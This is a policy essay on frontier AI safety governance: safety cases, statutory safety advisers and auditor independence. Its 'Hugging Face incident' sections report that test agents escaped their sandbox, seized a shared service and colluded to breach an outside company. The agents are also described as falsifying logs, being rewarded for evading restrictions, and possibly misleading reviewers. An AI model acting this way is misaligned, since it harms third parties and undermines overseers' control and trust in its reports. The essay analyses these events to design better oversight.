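Jonas Schuett, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, applied this model to AI companies in *Three Lines of Defense Against Risks from AI* (2023). He argued that it could reveal risks that nobody covers and help a board oversee its managers. In *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2023), he added that auditors could give the board a more accurate picture of the company's risks and serve as a contact point for whistleblowers. He also listed the drawbacks: internal audit slows work down, senior managers can capture it, and it depends on the auditors'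 ability to recognise bad practices. The last is a particular problem in AI, because few people have the necessary experience and most of them would probably rather build models.

OpenAI has people in some of these roles. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of internal safety leaders, assesses models and safeguards and makes recommendations to the company's leadership. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees safety practices. The advisory group resembles a risk function, but the company's leadership can overrule its recommendations.

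### Building a safety case

A developer also has to explain why the evidence from its indicators, reviews and audits shows that a model is safe. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) proposed that developers borrow the safety case to do this, and described four kinds of argument it could use. A developer can argue that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that strong enough controls would prevent one, or that the model is trustworthy even though it could do harm. For much more powerful systems, a developer might rely on the judgement of credible AI advisers.

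*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes how a developer would put together a safety case. The developer defines the scope, meaning the model, users and safeguards the case covers, then sets objectives, argues that the model meets them, and gives evidence for each argument. In the paper's sketch of a case for a model open to anyone with a free account, the objective is a chance below one in ten million per year that the model causes an event that kills 1,000 people or more. The developer supports this with an inability argument, in which experts choose abilities that a model would need to cause such an event, and tests show that the model lacks them.

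The sketch also has an expiry condition. It allows for a year of expected improvements and some further training, and the developer must write a new case once the model exceeds either allowance. This applies management of change to the safety argument itself. Buhl and colleagues say they don't claim such a case would be sound, even for near-future models.

The developer writes the safety case, an independent reviewer examines it, and a board or regulator then uses it to decide. The reviewer assumes the system is unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise. The developer has to show both that it followed its own safety plan and why following the plan makes this particular model safe enough.

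The argument that a model is unable to cause serious harm is the easiest to test, but it is also the first that a developer can no longer make. A company whose models can break into well-defended networks has to argue instead that its controls are adequate or that its models are trustworthy, and there is much less evidence for either claim. *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, a paper by safety assurance specialists, criticises the safety cases that AI researchers have sketched so far.

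OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that structured safety documentation should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model tries tasks and receives rewards for success. This goes further than proposing safety cases for release decisions. Ideally the documents would be full safety cases, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star" because each new level of capability brings complexity that aviation and nuclear power do not face.

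*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, describes in more detail how OpenAI reviews the safety case for a training run. Someone from another team looks for flaws in the case and writes a dissent report, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, then review the case, and each can veto the run. The leader responsible for the run is accountable for the safety case, and this counts in performance reviews. If a new finding, such as a security flaw, undermines the case, OpenAI starts a plan to pause every affected run. OpenAI was still putting these rules into practice in September, and in November it said it had introduced safety cases.

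The loss of a British military aircraft shows how a safety case can fail. In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and the Ministry of Defence had recently drawn up a safety case for the aircraft. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the independent *Nimrod Review* (2009), found that the case had missed the key dangers and that BAE had left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified". He concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss of the aircraft. But the people involved assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and they came to treat the safety case as a paperwork exercise.

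A developer under pressure to continue a training run could easily fall into the same habit, because whoever writes the safety case knows which conclusion everyone hopes for. OpenAI's dissent report is a sensible countermeasure because it gives someone the job of disagreeing, but the dissenter still works for the company and may also want the model finished. Buhl and colleagues also acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners believe they do.

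### The Hugging Face incident, step by step

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. The test environment should have had no route to the open internet, and OpenAI had switched off some safeguards so that the scores would show the models' full ability. Between 11 and 13 July, agents that had escaped this environment compromised parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts models and data for other developers. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

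METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. The investigation did not cover the effectiveness of the safeguards or OpenAI's response. The evidence on how OpenAI behaved therefore comes mostly from its August technical report, which is frank in places but is still the company's own account.

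**Hazard review.** Some of the ExploitGym tasks were impossible, roughly 30–40% by their creators' estimate, according to METR. After the attack, OpenAI found that no model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another came from this group. The research model's training had also made it unusually persistent. In a hazard study, reviewers would have asked what a very persistent model with hacking skills does when it cannot finish its task and some of its safeguards are off. OpenAI already had a hint of the answer from 8 May, when an agent with an impossible spreadsheet task tried to break through an internal service to reach the internet.

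An SMS would have required this review before the first run, whether or not the company planned to release the model. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published two months earlier, covers models that OpenAI has deployed externally, but covers those it uses internally only in some cases.

**Check of isolation.** OpenAI had blocked direct internet access, but the agents got around this through a shared internal service that supplied software. On 5 July, responders discovered that agents had taken administrator-level control of the service. They rebuilt it, fixed the weakness they knew about and resumed the hacking tests on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again just after midnight UTC on 8 July.

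Under the chemical rule, a rebuild like this would count as a modification and need a safety review before start-up. An AI developer's version of that review should test whether the whole environment can contain the models that will run in it, not just confirm that engineers have fixed the previous weakness. A test might not have found the new weakness, which nobody knew about at the time. But the agents found it within about a day, so a supervised trial of similar length would have had a reasonable chance of finding it too.

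**Monitoring and near misses.** By 26 May, agents had reached the internet through the shared service. Around the same time, an internal team noticed this forbidden access and the messages between agents. A 48-hour deadline like the one in the chemical rule would have required an investigation to begin more than six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

Delay was also more harmful than it would be at a chemical plant, because the research model was in training while these routes were open and could learn from using them. OpenAI later found that agents were sometimes rewarded for getting around their restrictions, and that probing of systems outside their task became more common during one of the training runs behind the model. Investigators of a near miss in training therefore have to ask what the model learned from it and whether to go back to an earlier checkpoint.

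OpenAI monitored its models' written reasoning mainly when staff used them for coding, rather than in research runs. It says the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, although the company is judging the new system on an attack it already understands. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the system adds an estimated 20% to the computing power needed for the activity it monitors.

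**Authority to stop.** On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the shared service to communicate, but on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. The agents continued for another week, until their activity overloaded the service. Even after the 5 July discovery, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message exchange or understand its significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI missed several warnings during this period and failed to act on them.

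Under an SMS, the on-call staff would have known in advance that an agent outside its permitted area means an automatic pause, and which person could lift it. OpenAI now has a rule of this kind. Staff who receive an alert about a likely breach of a critical security boundary are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

Stopping a model also requires knowing where it is running. OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work with this family of research models by 23 July, but then found another checkpoint in use, which it shut down on 29 July. A register of active checkpoints would have been useful here.

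**Notification.** Hugging Face discovered the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. On 20 July OpenAI connected the attack to its agents and informed Hugging Face, and it told the public the next day (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI acted quickly once it knew, but its disclosure came a week after the last attack. An SMS would have required OpenAI to notify any outside organisation whose systems a test agent had entered, however little damage the agent did. Agents had already used other people's exposed credentials on Hugging Face's site on 26 May, so a proper investigation then could have given Hugging Face several weeks' warning.

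After the incident, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the urgency to the incident and to early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the company's highest level of cybersecurity risk.

An SMS would not necessarily have prevented the attack. OpenAI already had an advisory group, a board committee, a response plan and alarms that worked. By its own account, it lacked a clear rule about which behaviour required escalation and who could decide to stop. An SMS could include that rule, but a company could still ignore it on a busy weekend.

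### Unknown failures and shared weaknesses

The worked example of 200 test runs is open to a serious objection because it includes only the routes to harm that somebody thought of and assumes that the safeguards fail independently. If isolation and monitoring each fail one time in ten, independent failures let one attempt in 100 past both. But if half of the isolation failures also disable the monitoring, 5.5 attempts in 100 get past both, and the yearly risk is more than five times the tolerance even though each safeguard passed its own test.

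The July incident supports the objection. The agents used flaws that nobody had known about, and they cooperated although the design treated them as separate. The records may also be unreliable. METR found that about 7% of the transcripts it examined contained entries that agents had successfully falsified, all of them small. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see. METR and OpenAI may be describing different logs. But if an agent that breaks out of its environment can also alter what the monitor reads, isolation and monitoring are not independent layers.

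The objection rules out any confident claim that the risk is 1%, but it is a much weaker argument against the rule about going on hold. A developer that cannot say how often its safeguards fail together has not shown that they reach the required threshold, so under Campos and colleagues' rule it has to wait. The danger is that it writes down an optimistic number instead, which is roughly what happened with the Nimrod.

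In the weeks before the attack, people at OpenAI saw signs of trouble on or about 26 May, on 27 June and on 5 July. A duty to investigate near misses or to pause when in doubt would have applied each time, without anyone having to estimate how likely an attack was or foresee which flaw the agents would use.

Engineers can also reduce shared weaknesses by treating safeguards that depend on the same service or password as one layer, and by testing safeguards together. OpenAI now calls for multiple overlapping and independent controls. By November, it had cut its research clusters off from the internet at several levels and was continuously using teams of its strongest models to try to break out.

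That last measure also has a weakness. METR had far too many transcripts for people to read, so it relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the other OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack. It found that these agents often adopted the point of view of those they were reviewing, and it could not rule out that the reviewers had misled the investigators. If closely related models do the work, test the containment and read the logs, they may well share blind spots, and another monitor of the same kind would do little to reduce the risk.

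## What do legally required safety advisers do in other hazardous industries?

Under OpenAI's new rules, everyone who reviews a training run works for OpenAI. In several older industries, the law requires companies to consult a qualified safety adviser. The law also specifies what the adviser must examine, and managers cannot abolish the post because they dislike the advice. However, the adviser is often an employee, so this does not amount to outside oversight.

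### Five roles in law

The dangerous goods safety adviser is probably the most common of these roles. Chapter 1.8.3 of ADR, the European agreement on carrying dangerous goods by road, requires companies that send, carry, pack, load, fill or unload such goods to have one. According to *Dangerous Goods Safety Adviser (DGSA)*, guidance from Ireland's Health and Safety Authority, the adviser can be the head of the company, an employee or a consultant, but must have passed an approved exam. The certificate lasts five years and lists the classes of goods it covers, according to the British government's guidance, *Dangerous goods safety advisers*, so someone certified only for flammable liquids can't advise a company that ships radioactive material.

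The UK's radiation protection adviser covers a narrower subject but is consulted earlier. Under regulation 14 of the Ionising Radiations Regulations 2017, an employer who works with radiation must consult a suitable adviser on the matters listed in Schedule 4, including plans for new installations and the acceptance into service of new or modified radiation sources. A hospital fitting out an X-ray room therefore has to consult an adviser about the shielding and warning lights before it starts using the machine. The adviser must meet competence criteria set by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) and may be a hospital employee.

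Condition 13 of the standard UK nuclear site licence requires the operator to appoint a nuclear safety committee. The committee must have at least seven members, including at least one who is independent of the operator's operations. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) approves the committee's terms of reference, can reject a member, and can specify matters that the operator must refer to it. For example, if an operator wants to keep an ageing reactor running after finding cracks in its core, the committee meets to examine the safety argument and give advice. ONR must receive a full record of the meeting within 14 days. The operator may reject the advice, but it must tell ONR that it intends to do so and explain why.

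The International Safety Management Code, which the main treaty on safety at sea makes binding, requires shipping companies to name a designated person ashore. This person monitors the safety of each ship, makes sure it gets adequate support from land, and has direct access to top management. The 1987 *Herald of Free Enterprise* disaster shows why that access matters. The ferry left Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. Captains had asked for lights on the bridge to show whether the doors were closed, but managers ashore had dismissed the idea.

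The US Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards advises the regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), instead of the company. Under the Atomic Energy Act, the NRC appoints up to 15 members for four-year terms. The committee must review every application to build or operate a commercial power reactor. The NRC can decide against the committee's advice, but the report becomes part of the public record of the application, so anyone can see when the NRC has done so.

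None of the five can order work to stop:

| | Who appoints | Qualification | Employee allowed? | What they review or report | Who receives it | Can they stop work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous goods safety adviser | The company | Exam certificate, valid for five years | Yes | Compliance, accidents and an annual report | Management, and authorities on request | No |
| Radiation protection adviser | The employer | Criteria set by HSE | Yes | Plans, new radiation sources and tests of safety features | The employer | No |
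| Nuclear safety committee | The site operator; ONR can reject members | Enough combined expertise for the matters referred | Yes, but at least one member must be independent | Matters that the licence, ONR or the operator refers | The operator, with a record to ONR | No, but ONR can order a shutdown |
| Designated person ashore | The shipping company | None fixed in the Code, but there is international guidance | Yes | Safety of each ship and support from land | The highest level of management | The Code gives no such power |
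| Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards | The NRC | None fixed in the Act | Members are part-time federal appointees | Reactor applications and safety standards | The NRC and the public | No, the NRC decides |

### A year in the job

Suppose the chemical plant sells some of its toxic liquid and ships it by road tanker. The Irish guidance says transport in tanks always requires an adviser, so the plant appoints one in writing.

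The adviser starts the year by monitoring. She checks how the plant classifies the liquid, whether the drivers have valid training certificates, and whether the emergency plan covers a leak during loading. She finds that two tanks need a leak test by March. The plant has no schedule for these tests, so she has it draw one up.

The adviser's duties include monitoring whether the company considers the special requirements of its goods when it buys vehicles. For example, if a manager wants to buy a cheap second-hand tanker, the adviser checks the tank's approval. If it does not cover the liquid the company plans to carry, she tells him so in writing. He can still buy the tanker, but using it for that liquid would break the law, and her letter would be evidence that he knew.

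In August, a hose splits during loading and a driver is badly burned. The adviser must write a report on a serious accident using a prescribed form, and ADR requires it to reach the authorities within a month. She finds that nobody had set a replacement date for the hose and recommends setting one for every hose on the site. Under the Irish guidance, the company is responsible for carrying out her recommendation.

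The annual report summarizes all of this. HSA offers a template with sections on the goods and quantities moved, packaging, tanks, vehicles, audits, accidents, training, security, visits by inspectors, and recommendations. The report goes to management, and the company must keep it for five years.

An inspector who visits the next spring can ask to see those reports and the evidence behind them, such as training certificates, audit records and completed checklists. If the August report recommended replacement dates for the hoses and they still have none, the plant's own adviser has already written down what the plant should have done, so the inspector doesn't need to work it out and the managers can't claim that nobody told them.

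Rail companies in the EU need both an adviser of this kind and a safety management system (SMS). Slides from ERA (2024), the EU's rail agency, list the duties of each, and the lists overlap on training, emergencies and accident investigation. Under the SMS, the company must do these things for all its hazards, and the adviser monitors whether it does them for dangerous goods.

### Why management stays responsible

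The rail and road rules both place the adviser "under the responsibility of the head of the undertaking". The reason is practical: the adviser can see that a hose needs replacing, but only the managers can spend the money or cancel the delivery. If the law moved responsibility to the adviser, a company could carry on as before and pay someone a modest fee to take the blame, and it might even look for an adviser who asked few questions.

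Advisers are still responsible for doing their own job. Earlier Irish guidance, HSA's *Guidance on the appointment and duties of a DGSA* (2019), says that they may not "cherry pick" their duties and that the role carries a legal duty of care. But IASA's *DGSA 25 years later* (2026), a draft survey of national associations of advisers, reports that Irish law assigns the adviser only a few specific offences: failing to write an annual report or a required accident report, and acting without a valid certificate. This seems about right, because it punishes advisers who leave no record without holding them liable for other people's decisions.

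Other countries treat advisers more harshly. According to the Turkish response to the survey, advisers are primarily responsible for errors or omissions in their duties and can face criminal penalties. The British response gives a maximum penalty of two years in prison and an unlimited fine. The threat of prison could make advisers more careful, or it could make them write reports that protect themselves and are of little use to anyone else. The survey has no data to show which effect is larger.

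ADR allows the head of a company to also be its safety adviser, which removes the separation between advice and responsibility. This may be acceptable for a haulier with two lorries, since nobody else there could fill the post, but it would make little sense at a company with thousands of employees.

### How well does the role work?

The Department for Transport's *Dangerous Goods Safety Adviser Call for Evidence Report 2025* (2025) is the best source on what dangerous goods safety advisers do in practice. It is based on answers from 268 UK advisers, about 12% of the total, collected between October 2024 and January 2025.

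Half of these advisers spend no more than five hours a week on advising, and one in seven spends less than an hour. Five of the 11 employers who answered also said their adviser spends less than an hour a week on it. These hours may be enough for a company with a few routine shipments, but they leave little time to look for unreported problems.

About 63% of the advisers are direct employees of one company. Of the 96 who do at least some work as outside contractors, 52 advise more than five companies and 19 advise at least 20. An adviser who works 1,750 hours a year for 50 clients has an average of 35 hours for each, including the annual report. Some respondents complained about cut-price consultancies and suggested limiting the number of clients. Türkiye limits individual advisers to four companies each, but IASA found formal limits in only two of 21 countries.

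Four in five advisers felt sufficiently supported by their organisation, and 71% had a reporting line to management. Most of those without one had a benign reason, such as owning the company, though a few complained that clients were unsupportive or that their advice was ignored. Only 68% felt confident about writing the annual report, and 95 advisers asked for a template or checklist. The Department for Transport has since published one, the *Carriage of dangerous goods annual audit template*. Without a common format, an inspector would find it hard to compare companies.

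Respondents repeatedly raised enforcement. They described companies that handle dangerous goods without any adviser, and asked for more roadside checks and published prosecutions. The department promised only to consider the role and resourcing of enforcement further. ADR itself has no enforcement provision, as HSE's *ADR, CDG Regs and Dangerous Goods Safety Advisors* points out, so each country has to supply its own penalties and inspectors.

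These answers are better evidence about working conditions than about safety, and it is still unknown after more than two decades how many accidents the role prevents. The advisers chose to take part, and the department did not compare accident rates at companies with and without an adviser. Other countries can't easily make that comparison either, because few have the statistics and only three could say how many companies had appointed an adviser. The associations that IASA surveyed widely believe that advisers improve competence and awareness, but they have an obvious interest in that conclusion.

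### How advice gets its force

An adviser who cannot stop work can still influence a company by keeping a record that someone with more power will read. Dangerous goods advisers depend almost entirely on this kind of influence. By default, authorities see the adviser's annual report only if they ask for it, so if inspectors never visit a company, the report may have no readers outside it. Some countries, including Poland, Portugal and Türkiye, have reduced this problem by setting a yearly deadline for completing or submitting the report.

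A duty to consult the adviser before acting lets the advice influence the decision. If the radiation adviser points out a missing warning light, fitting it costs little because the X-ray room is not yet in use, whereas by the time the dangerous goods adviser raises a similar fault in an annual report, the company may have run the risk for a year. The duty also makes it harder for managers to forget to ask, since failing to consult the adviser first is itself a breach that an inspector can establish from the dates.

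The nuclear committee combines both methods. The operator must bring certain matters to it, and ONR receives the record automatically. The duty to explain a rejection is especially useful because ONR has too few staff to study every decision at every site equally closely. When an operator gives notice that it plans to overrule the committee, inspectors know where to look first. This also gives the operator a reason to settle the disagreement before giving notice.

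An adviser's duties have to be specified in the law itself. In May 2025, President Trump's executive order on reforming the NRC directed the agency to reduce the reactor committee's staff and functions to the statutory minimum and to focus the committee's reviews on novel or noteworthy issues. The order could cut work that the committee did by custom, but not the reviews that Congress had written into the Act.

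### An illustration for AI developers

The nuclear committee is the best starting point for frontier AI. An AI version could work as follows, though the deadlines are invented and a real law would need much more detail.

The law would first have to say which developers need a committee. Dangerous goods rules mostly exempt companies that handle small quantities or do so rarely, but the thresholds vary. HSE interprets "occasionally" as one or two journeys a month, while Türkiye sets a limit of 20 tonnes a year. Conrad (2024) notes that the 2025 rules extended the exemption to companies that only occasionally send dangerous goods. For AI, the obvious measure of quantity is the computing power used in training, which is relatively easy to check but would miss a modest training run that gives an already dangerous model new tools and fewer safeguards. The law could also name some activities that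 always need an adviser, whatever the quantity, as the Irish rule for tanks does. One might be any run in which a model with strong hacking skills can execute code.

A developer covered by the law would appoint at least seven members, including people who understand model training, computer security, tests for dangerous capabilities and biological risks. At least two would come from outside the company, so that a meeting could still go ahead if one were absent. The regulator could reject a member, and the developer could not dismiss one without telling the regulator why.

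Thirty days before a large training run, the developer would send the committee its safety case and the evidence behind it. The committee would review at least the following:

| Subject | What the developer would have to show |
|---|---|
| Expected abilities | A forecast based on earlier models, and the safeguards required at each capability threshold |
| Tasks and rewards | How many tasks are impossible, and whether agents can earn rewards by breaking their restrictions |
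| Isolation | Results of a supervised escape test, including every internal service that agents share |
| Monitoring | Which activity nobody monitors, and why agents cannot alter the logs |
| Authority to stop | Who can stop the run on each shift, when they last practised, and where every checkpoint is running |
| Earlier warnings | Every near miss since the last large run, and what happened to each recommendation |

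The committee could then advise the developer to start, to start with conditions, or to wait. The regulator would receive the advice at the same time. If the developer wanted to reject any of it, it would have to give the regulator its reasons and wait ten working days before starting. Condition 13 has no fixed waiting period, but one seems necessary here because agents can escape within about a day, as OpenAI's did in July 2026. A regulator that learned of a disagreement after the start might learn of it too late. The regulator would have the power to forbid the run, and the developer's accountable executive would remain responsible for the decision.

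Any change that needs a full management-of-change review, such as a new tool or a repair after a security problem, would send the run back to the committee. For urgent proposals, Condition 13 lets an operator use a faster procedure that ONR has approved in advance. An AI developer could keep three committee members on call for urgent reviews. Before OpenAI resumed its hacking tests in July, those members would have required a written answer on whether anyone had tested the rebuilt environment with agents as capable as those that had just escaped.

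An annual report would be far too slow for near misses like those at OpenAI in late May. The committee would need to learn of them within days, and from the incident log itself, because a summary by the research team might leave out important entries. Its members would also need enough time to read the log. An adviser who works one hour a week, like some in the British survey, could not keep up with a single large training run.

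Managers could also deflect blame after an accident by telling the public that independent experts had approved the run. The law can weaken this defence by stating that the committee's advice does not show that the developer met its own duties, but it can't stop the developer from citing the advice in public.

The rulebook is the hardest part to copy for AI. HSE describes ADR as so prescriptive that a careful reader can find the answer to most problems in it, so the dangerous goods adviser spends much of her time checking whether a company follows it. A nuclear committee relies more on judgement, but its members share decades of experience with reactors. An AI committee would at first have neither detailed rules nor comparable experience, and would probably begin by checking whether the developer follows its own safety plan. The developer could then pass more easily by promising less, unless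 the law also let the committee find the plan inadequate.

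## What makes an outside overseer independent?

A safety committee at an AI company is useful only if its members are willing to call the company's safety plan inadequate. Bringing in outsiders does not guarantee this. A consultant who gets most of her income from one developer may have more reason to keep quiet than an employee the developer cannot easily fire.

An overseer is independent to the extent that the company cannot reward or punish them for their findings, or decide what they may see or publish. Anyone with the contract and a few disclosures can check the arrangements that influence an overseer's motives, though nobody can inspect the motives themselves.

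### Seven things to check

Suppose the owner of the chemical plant hires a laboratory to test its relief valves. Each row below describes a different way the owner could get a better report without making the valves safer.

| What to check | What can go wrong if the owner controls it |
|---|---|
| Who selects the overseer | The owner picks the laboratory with the highest pass rate |
| Who pays | The laboratory softens a finding to keep a client, or accepts a fee too low to cover the tests |
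| Who can dismiss | The owner ends the contract after the first bad result and hires another laboratory |
| Who sets the scope | The laboratory tests only the new valves, so its accurate report leaves out the old ones |
| Who controls access | Staff know the date of each visit and clean the valves the night before |
| Who controls publication | The owner publishes the passes and withholds the failures |
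| Where the overseer's staff work next | An engineer who hopes for a job at the plant gives it the benefit of the doubt |

A good answer to one question does not make up for a bad answer to another. Even a laboratory that the state pays and the owner cannot dismiss will learn little if the owner chooses which valves it sees. Scope is probably the easiest to overlook, because an honest report can still leave out what matters most. For example, METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked.

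An overseer paid by a company can still criticize it. BP paid for the Baker Panel, which was very critical of BP. But a federal agency had called for the panel, and it was a single job, so its members had little repeat business to lose, unlike most auditors, who hope their clients will hire them again.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how payment and selection affect auditors comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested what happens when polluting plants there no longer choose and pay their own auditors.

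Since 1996, many of the state's more polluting plants have had to submit an annual environmental audit. Under the ordinary system, the plant hires a private audit firm, which visits three times a year, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the plant and the state regulator. This system already had safeguards. Auditors needed relevant degrees and a new certificate every two years. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off a firm that filed inaccurate reports.

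The audit system still worked badly. Plants and auditors told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees (about $200), while proper measurements at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees. Some auditors therefore could not have been taking all the measurements.

The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two regions during 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly placed 233 plants in a reformed system and left 240 in the old one. The reform had four parts:

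- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and leave a small profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers call these repeat readings back-checks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

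Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked some plants in the old system, whose auditors did not expect it. For soot and dust from boilers, the auditors had reported only 7% of plants over the legal limit, but the colleges found 59% over it. The auditors had also reported 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit, while the colleges found only 19% in that range. The auditors seem to have made up numbers that would pass without looking suspiciously good.

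Across all pollutants, 29% of readings in the old system falsely showed that a plant complied. The reform cut this share by about 80%, to roughly 5%. Some audit firms worked in both systems at once, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant when the central pool paid it. Better auditors joining the reformed system therefore cannot explain the difference.

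About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at the plants themselves. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the reform (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary). For organic pollution in waste water, that difference would be about 43 milligrams per litre at plants that discharge without further treatment. The average at those plants was 191 milligrams per litre, and the legal limit was 30.

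This result is less certain than the one on false reporting because a few very dirty plants in the old system contribute a lot to it. Capping the most extreme readings reduces the effect to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues argue that the extreme readings are genuine, since those plants had long records of violations. Air pollution hardly changed. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could easily be due to chance.

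The improvement came from the dirtiest plants, probably because they faced the harshest response from the regulator. When its own inspectors found a plant at more than ten times the limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities over 70% of the time. For plants only slightly over the limit, it did so less than 10% of the time. The owners of the dirtiest plants therefore had the most to lose from an honest report. About 30% of plants in the reformed system submitted no audit, about the same share as in the old one, so changing the auditors' incentives did nothing about plants that ignored the rule.

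The researchers also tested extra state inspections, raising the number from about two a year to four. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), a separate report on the trial, gives preliminary results. Inspectors cited more plants for violations, but pollution did not fall significantly. The estimated fall of 0.1 standard deviations is too imprecise to rule out a modest benefit.

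### Which part of the reform worked?

Every plant in the reformed system received all the reforms together, so the experiment cannot show which ones were necessary. Random assignment might have caused most of the effect by stopping plants from shopping for a lenient auditor. But the auditors' average pay also rose from about 24,000 rupees to 45,000, and perhaps they had only needed enough money to do the job. Fear of the back-checks could also explain the effect.

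To separate the effects of the four parts, the researchers would have needed to test every combination of them. That would have meant 16 groups of about 30 plants each, too few plants per group to detect anything but a very large effect.

When the accuracy bonus began, reported pollution at the reformed plants jumped by 0.26 standard deviations compared with the others. This suggests that the bonus made auditors more truthful, but it began everywhere at the start of 2010, so something else that changed then could be responsible. Weaker evidence suggests that a recent back-check made auditors more accurate at plants in the old system.

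Duflo and colleagues also argue convincingly that the parts depend on one another. If nobody checks the readings, an auditor can simply keep a higher fee or pass some of it back to the plant. If plants still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency remains valuable even with some back-checks. Random assignment would not help much if the fee were too low to pay for the measurements.

An AI law that copied only the central pool would therefore be relying on something nobody has tested. Back-checks would also be harder to copy than they look. In Gujarat, both teams measured the same pollutants at the same outlet with the same methods, but two competent teams testing the same AI model can get different results because one gives it better tools or more attempts. If a regulator paid assessors for agreeing with a second team, it might discourage them from trying attacks the second team had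 not thought of. It would make more sense for the second team to repeat a sample of the first team's tests exactly, then run some of its own.

### Enron and its auditor

Enron, an American energy company, hid large debts from investors and went bankrupt in 2001, destroying thousands of jobs and pensions. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved its accounts. In 2000, Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work, including consulting. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) says that Andersen ignored signs of fraud because it did not want to upset a valuable client.

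Andersen's partners could have helped a fraud without deliberately deciding to. Duflo and colleagues cite work by Bazerman and others suggesting that auditors who are deeply involved in a client's interests cannot stay impartial, even if they mean to be honest. If so, urging auditors to be objective will not help much, but changing who pays them might.

In 2002, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created a nonprofit board that decides who may audit public companies, investigates auditors and can fine them. The law also limits the consulting that an auditor may sell to a company it audits. The partner in charge of the audit must hand over after five years, and members of the audit team must wait a year before taking certain senior finance jobs at the client.

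Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, wanted to go further and force companies to change audit firms periodically, but Congress did not adopt this. The audited company still selects and pays its auditor, although a committee of its board, rather than its managers, now makes the choice. In 2013, Duflo and colleagues knew of no enacted reform, in any industry, that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors.

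### Boeing's employees as the regulator's representatives

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor caused new flight-control software to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the aircraft as safe in 2017, but Boeing's own employees had done much of the checking.

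American law allows the FAA to delegate certification work to a manufacturer's qualified employees. These authorised representatives act on the FAA's behalf while the manufacturer pays their salaries. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure after an 18-month investigation, concluded that the FAA had delegated too much and that Boeing's representatives could not act independently of the company. In a survey Boeing ran in 2016, 39% of the representatives said they had experienced "undue pressure".

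The staff found several cases in which representatives did not pass on important safety information to the FAA because no rule required them to. Some of these representatives had raised their concerns inside Boeing. The report says that a fuller FAA review might have prevented the crashes, which is a weaker claim than saying that delegation caused the crashes.

The FAA had already investigated Boeing for earlier violations and found that employees who were supposed to represent the FAA were representing Boeing instead. In a 2015 settlement, Boeing agreed that the two most senior people in its delegation programme would not advocate for the company, and that it would introduce a safety management system. Boeing paid $12 million and faced up to $24 million more if it broke the agreement. Its gross profit from 2010 to 2015 was over $80 billion. The Washington Post reported in June 2019 that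 Boeing had missed some of its obligations and that the FAA had not imposed the extra penalty.

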